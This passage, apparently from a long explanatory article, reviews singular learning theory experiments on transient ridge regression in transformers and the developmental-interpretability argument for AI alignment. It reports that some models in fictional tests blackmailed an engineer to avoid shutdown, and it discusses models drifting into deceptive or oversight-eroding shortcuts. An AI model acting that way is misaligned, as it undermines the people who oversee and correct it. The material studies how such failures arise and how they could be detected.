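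The first two directions account for 27.5% of the variance. The first follows the general progress of training. The second matches the difference between ridge and the memorising predictor, although the PCA data included neither predictor. On this map, networks with M up to 128 ended near the memorising predictor, those with M of 362 or more ended near ridge, and those with M of 182 or 256 ended in between. From M = 16 to M = 128, the networks moved toward ridge before turning toward the memorising predictor, and this detour became larger as M increased. The loss on new tasks was lowest after about 2,600 steps for M = 16 and after 14,700 for M = 128.

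Carroll and colleagues note that a curved path in a PCA plot is weak evidence by itself, because even a random walk produces smooth curves with turning points. They trust the detour only because the loss on new tasks changes direction at the same time. Three smaller architectures showed the same pattern.

### Loss against complexity

If networks prefer simple solutions, that would explain why ridge appears, and if they prefer accurate ones, that would explain why it fades. Carroll and colleagues wanted one explanation for both, and took it from the free energy formula. Let ΔL be the extra loss of ridge compared with memorising, and Δλ the extra learning coefficient of memorising compared with ridge. The log-odds of ridge against memorising are then the difference between the two free energies:

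log-odds ≈ Δλ log n − nΔL.

If both differences are positive, the switch works as it did for the two wells. Ridge is favoured while log n / n is greater than ΔL/Δλ, and memorising is favoured after that. With invented values of Δλ = 20 and ΔL = 0.01, the switch comes at about n = 19,800. Halving ΔL moves it to about n = 42,600.

With few tasks, memorising should be more accurate and simpler than ridge, so training should go straight to it. As the number of tasks M grows, the memorising solution has more to store and its advantage in loss shrinks. Training should then reach ridge first and stay there longer, and for large enough M it should still be there when the run ends. This argument treats training steps like data points in Bayesian learning, which is an analogy and not a theorem. It also assumes that the smaller terms in the two solutions' free energies cancel.

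Carroll and colleagues computed the loss gap from the exact predictors, and it shrank with M as expected. They estimated λ from the fully trained networks instead, because it depends on the architecture and so has no value for an ideal predictor. Among networks that memorised, the estimate rose with M and passed the value for ridge at about the point where transient ridge begins. This is the strongest result in the paper, because the crossing is where it should be if the explanation is correct.

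Other results fit the explanation less well. Above M = 32, the estimate for memorising networks stopped rising, although the explanation implies that it should keep rising. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may have only partly learned the memorising solution. The sampling was least reliable for the final checkpoints of runs with small M, where the chains had not fully settled, though the remaining drift was probably small. For large M, no network reached the memorising solution, so nobody could measure its λ, and the claim that this solution is much more complex than ridge remains untested.

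They also tracked λ during training. For the smaller values of M that show the detour, estimated λ jumped at about the time the network left ridge, as expected if the network was moving to a more complex solution. For larger values of M, the jump was weak or missing. A general fall in λ late in training, like the one in the earlier regression study, may have hidden it.

The networks that never leave ridge are a bigger problem, because according to the formula, memorising should be favoured for every finite M if n is large enough. Carroll and colleagues considered several explanations but reached no firm conclusion. The network may be too small to store so many tasks, and smaller architectures did have slightly lower thresholds. Training may have been too short, but near the threshold the turning point was not close to the end of the run. The network may also lose its ability to change as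 its weights collapse, or training may not follow the Bayesian pattern.

### Other accounts of the same behaviour

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reached a similar explanation by a different route and made it quantitative. They modelled a network's output as a weighted average of a memorising and a generalising predictor. After N training steps, the log-odds of memorising are

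γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔK,

where ΔL is again the loss gap and ΔK is the difference in complexity. For complexity they used the compressed size of each predictor's code and data, raised to a power β. This measure does not depend on the architecture, so they could calculate it for both predictors, which Carroll and colleagues could not do with λ. They fitted only α, β and γ, and the model predicted the outputs of regression transformers with an average R² of 0.97, where 1 would be perfect. It also predicted that the time until memorising takes over grows faster than in proportion to the number of tasks, and their experiments agreed.

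This supports the general idea of a trade-off between loss and complexity, but not λ specifically. The complexity penalty grows with log n in the SLT formula, while in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula it is fixed from the start and evidence grows more slowly than the number of training steps. Their exponents are also fitted, which gives the model some freedom. Their results suggest that the networks that never leave ridge were trained too briefly. In a simpler setting, predicting draws from urns, even networks trained on very many tasks kept drifting slowly towards memorising.

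Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, instead explained the behaviour by how fast different circuits form. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K Markov chains, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. The best generalising method uses an induction head, which takes about the same number of training steps to form whatever K is, while memorising takes longer as K grows. With fewer than about 94 chains, the network memorises first and the induction head never forms. With more chains, the induction head forms first, but the network later switches to memorising. Close to the threshold, networks that differed only in their random starting weights either formed the induction head or did not, with few intermediate cases.

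Gibson and colleagues tested this by changing the learning speeds. The threshold roughly doubled when they slowed the learning of the generalising circuit, and rose about tenfold when they sped up memorising by telling the network which chain it was seeing. The slowing result is hard to explain with loss and λ alone. Slowing changed how the network learned but not what any setting of the weights computes, so the threshold changed even though the loss landscape and the learning coefficients stayed the same. If regression transformers behave the same way, λ may help determine which solution the network settles on in the long run, but the start of the detour also depends on learning speed.

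They also suggest a possible answer to the question that Carroll and colleagues left open. The time a network spent generalising before it memorised grew so quickly with K that, by extrapolation, it becomes infinite at about 7,000 chains. In a simplified model, the corresponding limit depended mostly on how much the last part of the circuit could store and retrieve. Limited capacity therefore probably explains why some networks trained on Markov chains never switch. It is less clear whether it also explains the regression networks, which have 2.65 million parameters but stop switching at only a few hundred tasks.

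*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) also describes a race, in which in-context learning is the faster strategy but training eventually favours another. When the researchers made the examples in the context match the one in the question, the other strategy lost its long-run advantage and in-context learning persisted. This also fits Carroll's formula if matching the examples removes the loss gap, because that removes the term that grows fastest with n.

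### Extensions of the method

A single λ for a whole network shows only large changes. Hoogland and colleagues note that Wang and others have since estimated separate coefficients for parts of a network, such as individual attention heads, and for different kinds of data.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, used similar sampling to measure how much one training example affects another. They sampled parameter settings near a checkpoint and computed the covariance between the losses on two examples. A positive covariance means that giving more weight to one example lowers the loss on the other. If the posterior is divided between two phases, with shares π and 1 − π, the covariance includes an extra term, which is π(1 − π) times the difference between the phases' average losses on the first example, times the same difference for the second.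 This term is largest when the shares are equal, so influence can peak in the middle of a transition, and it can also change sign.

Both effects appeared in a small network that learned the features of animals and plants. The example "dog" helped with "sparrow" while the network was learning to tell animals from plants, but hurt later, when it was learning to tell mammals from birds. Retraining without "dog" gave a similar pattern. Removing an example for only a short period did the most damage when its measured influence was highest.

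In the Pythia models, a public family of language models with saved checkpoints, the influence between tokens that repeat an earlier pattern began to strengthen after about 128 steps and peaked at around 30,000. Earlier work had found that the induction circuit follows a similar course. Lee and colleagues also trained a small language model and gave extra weight to repeated patterns just as the induction circuit began to form. This sped up the circuit's formation much more than making the same change earlier.

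These interventions provide good evidence that the timing of data matters, which the studies of λ alone could not. They are weaker evidence for SLT, because Lee and colleagues could derive the pattern in the animal network directly from the equations of gradient descent, without using a posterior. Lee and colleagues name the link between Bayesian learning and SGD as the main theoretical gap in their work.

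## The argument that this helps AI alignment

Carroll planned to include a post on SLT and alignment in his 2023 sequence, *Distilling Singular Learning Theory*. Instead, he added a note referring readers to *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, a research agenda by Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and two others (2023). Carroll reviewed a draft of the agenda but is not an author.

Carroll's own statements about safety are brief. The 2024 post *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, which Jesse Hoogland published and Carroll lists on his profile, says that the stages in small transformers make developmental interpretability a "viable" research agenda. It ends with "We now think this is actually going to work," where "this" means understanding networks through their development. The post makes no argument about safety. In the impact statement of the transient ridge paper, however, Carroll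 and colleagues wrote that a model's internal structure determines how it behaves outside its training distribution, and therefore how safe it is. They called understanding how that structure develops "an integral part of (though not alone sufficient for)" ensuring that advances in deep learning turn out well.

The position paper *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. Carroll is the seventh of its eight authors.

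### The steps of the argument

1. Training data shape the loss landscape. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that most alignment methods work by changing the data. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model on people's preferences between answers.
2. The geometry of the landscape governs which structures form in the network, and when. Hoogland and colleagues offered a version of this in 2023 as a conjecture, that most sudden changes seen in training are phase transitions in the sense of SLT.
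3. These structures decide how the network behaves in new situations. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues and the transient ridge paper both state this.
4. By watching the structures form, researchers could detect unsafe behaviour early or prevent it. This comes from the 2023 agenda. Hoogland (2023), in *Developmental Interpretability*, described the goal as tools for "detecting, locating, interpreting, and preventing" the sudden onset of dangerous capabilities.

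The claim about data is true almost by definition, because the loss is an average over the data. The claim that a network's internal computation determines its outputs is also hard to deny. It is less clear whether the structures researchers can identify are the ones that matter, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that nobody has yet worked out the mathematical link between structure and generalisation. The conjecture about geometry rests on the small experiments described earlier, which did not settle how the Bayesian posterior relates to SGD.

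The 2023 agenda's modest promise is to detect when a network's structure changes, trace the change to particular weights, and relate it to existing structures. People who test models would then know when and where to look, which would lower the "alignment tax", the extra cost of making a system safe. Ideally, developers could prevent a network from becoming deceptive, or stop training when they saw it happening. The agenda's ambitious promise is to read a finished network's "program" from the record of its phase transitions. A result in logic that identifies certain programs with a record of the steps that built them inspired this idea.

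### Why good training data may not be enough

Two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers in different ways, so they may behave differently on inputs unlike any in training. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that testing a model's behaviour is not enough to show that it is safe.

They then argue that there would still be a problem if the data singled out aligned behaviour as the one best solution. Suppose a network can learn either the aligned solution, which is complex, or a misaligned shortcut, which is simpler but has a slightly higher loss. As with ridge and memorising, if δ is the shortcut's extra loss and Δλ the aligned solution's extra learning coefficient, the posterior favours the shortcut for as long as

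n / log n < Δλ / δ.

As an invented example, let Δλ be 100, and suppose the shortcut goes wrong on one example in 1,000, adding 1 unit of loss each time. Then δ is 0.001, and the posterior favours the shortcut until n reaches about 1.4 million. If the shortcut goes wrong on only one example in 100,000, the posterior favours it until n reaches about 190 million. Mistakes in rare situations are therefore the slowest to disappear, even if those situations matter most for safety. If those situations never occur in the training data, δ is zero and the posterior always favours the shortcut.

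In the theory, we do get what we asked for with enough data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues warn that developers could undo this by compressing a trained model to run on a phone or robot, since compression gives up some accuracy to reduce complexity.

However, the formula does not show which solution is aligned. The position paper cites Carroll's regression experiment as evidence that the same trade-off occurs in deep learning. But in that experiment the simpler solution, ridge, was the one that worked on new tasks, so the preference for simplicity helped generalisation. The argument that this preference works against alignment assumes that aligned behaviour is the more complex option. The paper's reason is that human values involve many edge cases and subtle distinctions, while a rule of thumb that usually gives the right answer can be much simpler. This is plausible, but the paper does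 not measure λ for aligned or misaligned behaviour. A language model that has already learned a lot about human values from its training text might need little extra complexity to act on them.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also worry about patterns that are common in real data but that we would not want a model to act on. One is that certain subgoals are useful for almost any goal, which is called instrumental convergence. Another is that people make worse decisions than a very capable AI would. A model that learned this might stop giving weight to what people want without openly contradicting them, so human oversight would become a formality. The researchers also note that a little further training can undo safety training, which suggests that it leaves only shallow structures in the network.

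They recommend two lines of research. One is to give interpretability a mathematical basis. The other, which they call "patterning", is to learn which patterns in the data produce which behaviour, so that developers can gradually move from indirect to direct control over what a model learns.

The paper answers two objections. The first is that trial and error has been enough so far and may continue to be. The paper replies that engineers built steam engines without much theory, but needed thermodynamics once they pushed engines to extreme pressures and people died in accidents. Hoogland uses the same comparison in his talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. This is a reasonable argument for having some theory, but not for SLT in particular. The precedent is also not encouraging, because in the paper's account the accidents came before the theory.

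The second objection is that networks may be too complicated to understand. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that researchers have already found meaningful structure in large language models using simple interpretability tools. They still consider it "quite plausible" that the degree of understanding needed for safety is out of reach.

### Could a dangerous change go unnoticed?

The 2023 agenda lists four ways it could fail, which it calls "Axes of Failure". Phase transitions may be too rare, with most important structures forming gradually. They may be so frequent that nobody can tell which ones matter. Each may involve most of the network, so researchers would have to interpret the whole network every time. Or the structures may be too isolated from each other for researchers to combine them into an understanding of the finished model. When Timaeus launched in October 2023, it said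 the strongest critique it knew of was uncertainty about how common transitions are and whether they make a good target for alignment.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought the case for the agenda was stronger than its proponents suggested. He argued that a network changes slowly between transitions, so anyone watching can see where its behaviour is heading. This extrapolation fails at transitions, so safety researchers most need to detect those. The argument assumes that somebody is measuring the right behaviour, since even a slow change can otherwise go unnoticed. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, called the agenda one of the most interesting in the field but doubted that transitions should be its central object. She thought alignment most needed a theory of generalisation, whether or not transitions are involved.

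In Carroll's own experiment, the estimated λ barely changed when some of the networks moved away from ridge. The researchers knew about the move because they were also testing the networks on new tasks. If they had relied on λ alone, they could have missed it.

Murfet expects transitions to come in a range of sizes. Researchers would find the large ones first, such as the onset of in-context learning, and would need better tools and more computing power to find the small ones. In the comments on the launch announcement, he wrote that the method could be useless for alignment if there are a few large transitions that are easy to see without new theory, then a wide gap in size, and everything that matters for alignment is among the very small ones.

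Detecting a stage also doesn't explain it. The plateaus in λ showed when the stages of the two transformers occurred, but researchers had to design separate measurements by hand to find out what had changed. There may be no such measurement for a kind of structure that nobody has described before, such as one that supports deception.

*Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* suggests, as a rough guide, that a rise in λ means new structure is forming and a fall means the network is compressing what it has learned. Contrary to this guide, λ fell in the language model's third stage while new heads were forming, a fall the post calls "mysterious". Its authors expected later tools to show where circuits form and what they do, as well as when. Estimating λ separately for individual attention heads is a step toward this.

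A warning before a change happens would be more useful still. Mikhail Samin asked under the 2023 agenda whether researchers could tell from a network what it was about to learn. Murfet replied that performance on training and test data lags behind a transition, and that λ had given an earlier signal in the toy autoencoder. He did not know whether the signal would come early enough to catch a structure when it starts to form, but he guessed that the transition itself contains the information needed to understand it.

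### Frontier models and the risk of speeding up AI

The transformers in Carroll's two studies had at most about 3 million parameters. In a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Hoogland said Timaeus wanted to scale its tools up to frontier models as quickly as possible. In 2026, Resolution, a new organisation that Timaeus researchers helped found, described Murfet's programme as one of the few in alignment to connect pure theory to practical applications "at billion-parameter scale". That is far larger than the models in Carroll's studies, but probably still much smaller than the most capable models.

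Access may be as hard a problem as size. To watch a model develop, researchers need checkpoints from throughout its training, and for frontier models, only the companies that train them have these. Resolution expects that AI companies may refuse to share their best models with outside groups that lack strong security, and it plans "no large training runs" of its own. Unless a company adopts the method itself, outside researchers may have to study smaller models and hope the results carry over to frontier models.

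Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues name reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own actions, as a further theoretical challenge. Watanabe's theorem assumes independent data points from a fixed source, but in reinforcement learning the model's behaviour affects the data it receives next. This challenge has become more important as companies use reinforcement learning to train models that reason and act as agents.

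Samin also asked whether the ability to predict transitions would help people build more capable AI. Murfet's reply did not address this. Timaeus acknowledged the risk when it launched and said it was taking advice. When asked about publication, it said it decided project by project rather than publishing by default, and that its current projects posed no significant risk of this kind. Resolution intends to publish openly and quickly by default, after checking results for possible misuse.

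The risk is inherent in the approach, because a method for controlling what a network learns would work for skills as well as values. Lee and colleagues, for example, made the induction circuit form faster by emphasising repeated patterns at the right moment. The experiment used a small model and a well-known circuit, so it is unlikely to have helped anyone build a stronger system. But if patterning worked on frontier models, it would be commercially valuable for reasons unrelated to safety.

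### How alignment training generalised in Claude

The AI company Anthropic has studied how alignment training generalises, but without using SLT. Its researchers put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas and found that some would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In the follow-up *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out of Anthropic's Claude models.

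Training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than later models did. Training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas worked better. It also reduced misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the training examples looked quite different from the test. The model also did better on a broader alignment assessment. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that this worked because the examples teach ethical reasoning and not just correct answers. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut misbehaviour by more than two thirds.

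These results support part of the argument in *You Are What You Eat*. Two kinds of training data gave similar scores on one test but different behaviour elsewhere, so the test score alone was a poor guide to safety. Training on scenarios like the test may have taught the model a shortcut, such as not blackmailing anyone in a story of that type. Anthropic thinks the original problem also came from training data, mainly internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, as Ars Technica reported in 2026 under the headline *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*.

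The results also support the opposing view, because Anthropic made this progress by experiment, without measuring λ or using a theory of phases. Anthropic could not have used the position paper to predict which dataset would generalise better. But Anthropic's explanation is a hypothesis its researchers formed after seeing the results, and they needed broad tests to discover that the narrower training had failed. A theory that predicted such failures would be valuable, but SLT has not yet provided one.

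Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, report a result that is harder to fit into the two-term formula. Before alignment training, they trained models on documents discussing a "Model Spec", a description of how the model should behave. Two models then received identical alignment training but ended up with different values, depending on which spec their documents discussed. In Bayesian terms, the earlier documents act like a prior for the later training. The prior affects only the smaller terms of the free energy, which the position paper assumes cancel out. Counting the documents as part of the training data instead preserves the general claim that data shape behaviour. But when the final stage of training is short, the smaller terms may matter more than λ log n.

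### Carroll's applied work and the successor to Timaeus

Carroll works on AI safety at the Gradient Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in Sydney. According to a December 2025 copy of his staff page, he builds tools for safety assurance using SLT.

His best-known work there is on a different subject, the risks that arise when several AI agents interact within one organisation. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) sets out ways to assess these risks. Carroll is the third of its four authors, and the Australian government's industry department supported the work. In its *2025 Impact Report*, Gradient Institute calls it the world's first report on this subject and says major Australian organisations have used it to draw up governance checklists. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 also refers to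 it. The institute presents it as a practical method for organisations that use agents and does not mention SLT in connection with it.

In another project, the Gradient Institute worked in 2025 with Timaeus and the UK government's AI Security Institute on ways to identify a model's abilities before they become visible in use. The impact report does not name the researchers or the method. It says that the UK institute reviewed the work and encouraged its publication, which was due in 2026. If the method uses SLT and gives correct warnings, the project would support the alignment argument much more directly than the studies of small transformers do.

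In June 2026 Murfet, Hoogland and others from Timaeus joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute to found a nonprofit called Sequent. Two weeks later they renamed it Resolution because a software verification company was already using the name Sequent, according to *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*. Irving, previously chief scientist at the UK institute, leads Resolution's research. The funder Coefficient Giving has granted Resolution up to $160 million, of which $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs.

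SLT is one of several approaches at Resolution, whose founders say they know of none that is highly likely to succeed alone. Others include scalable oversight, which uses AI systems to help people supervise more capable ones, and game theory. Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that the organisation has also added a team for agent foundations, the theory of how minds and agents work. The founders expect SLT to provide "the knobs" (when to intervene in training to influence a model most) "but not the settings for those knobs" (how the model should behave). They look to scalable oversight for the settings. This role is narrower than the 2023 agenda suggested, and it fits Carroll's statement that understanding development is not sufficient by itself.

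The launch announcement does not list Carroll among the founders, although it says that other Timaeus researchers will join.
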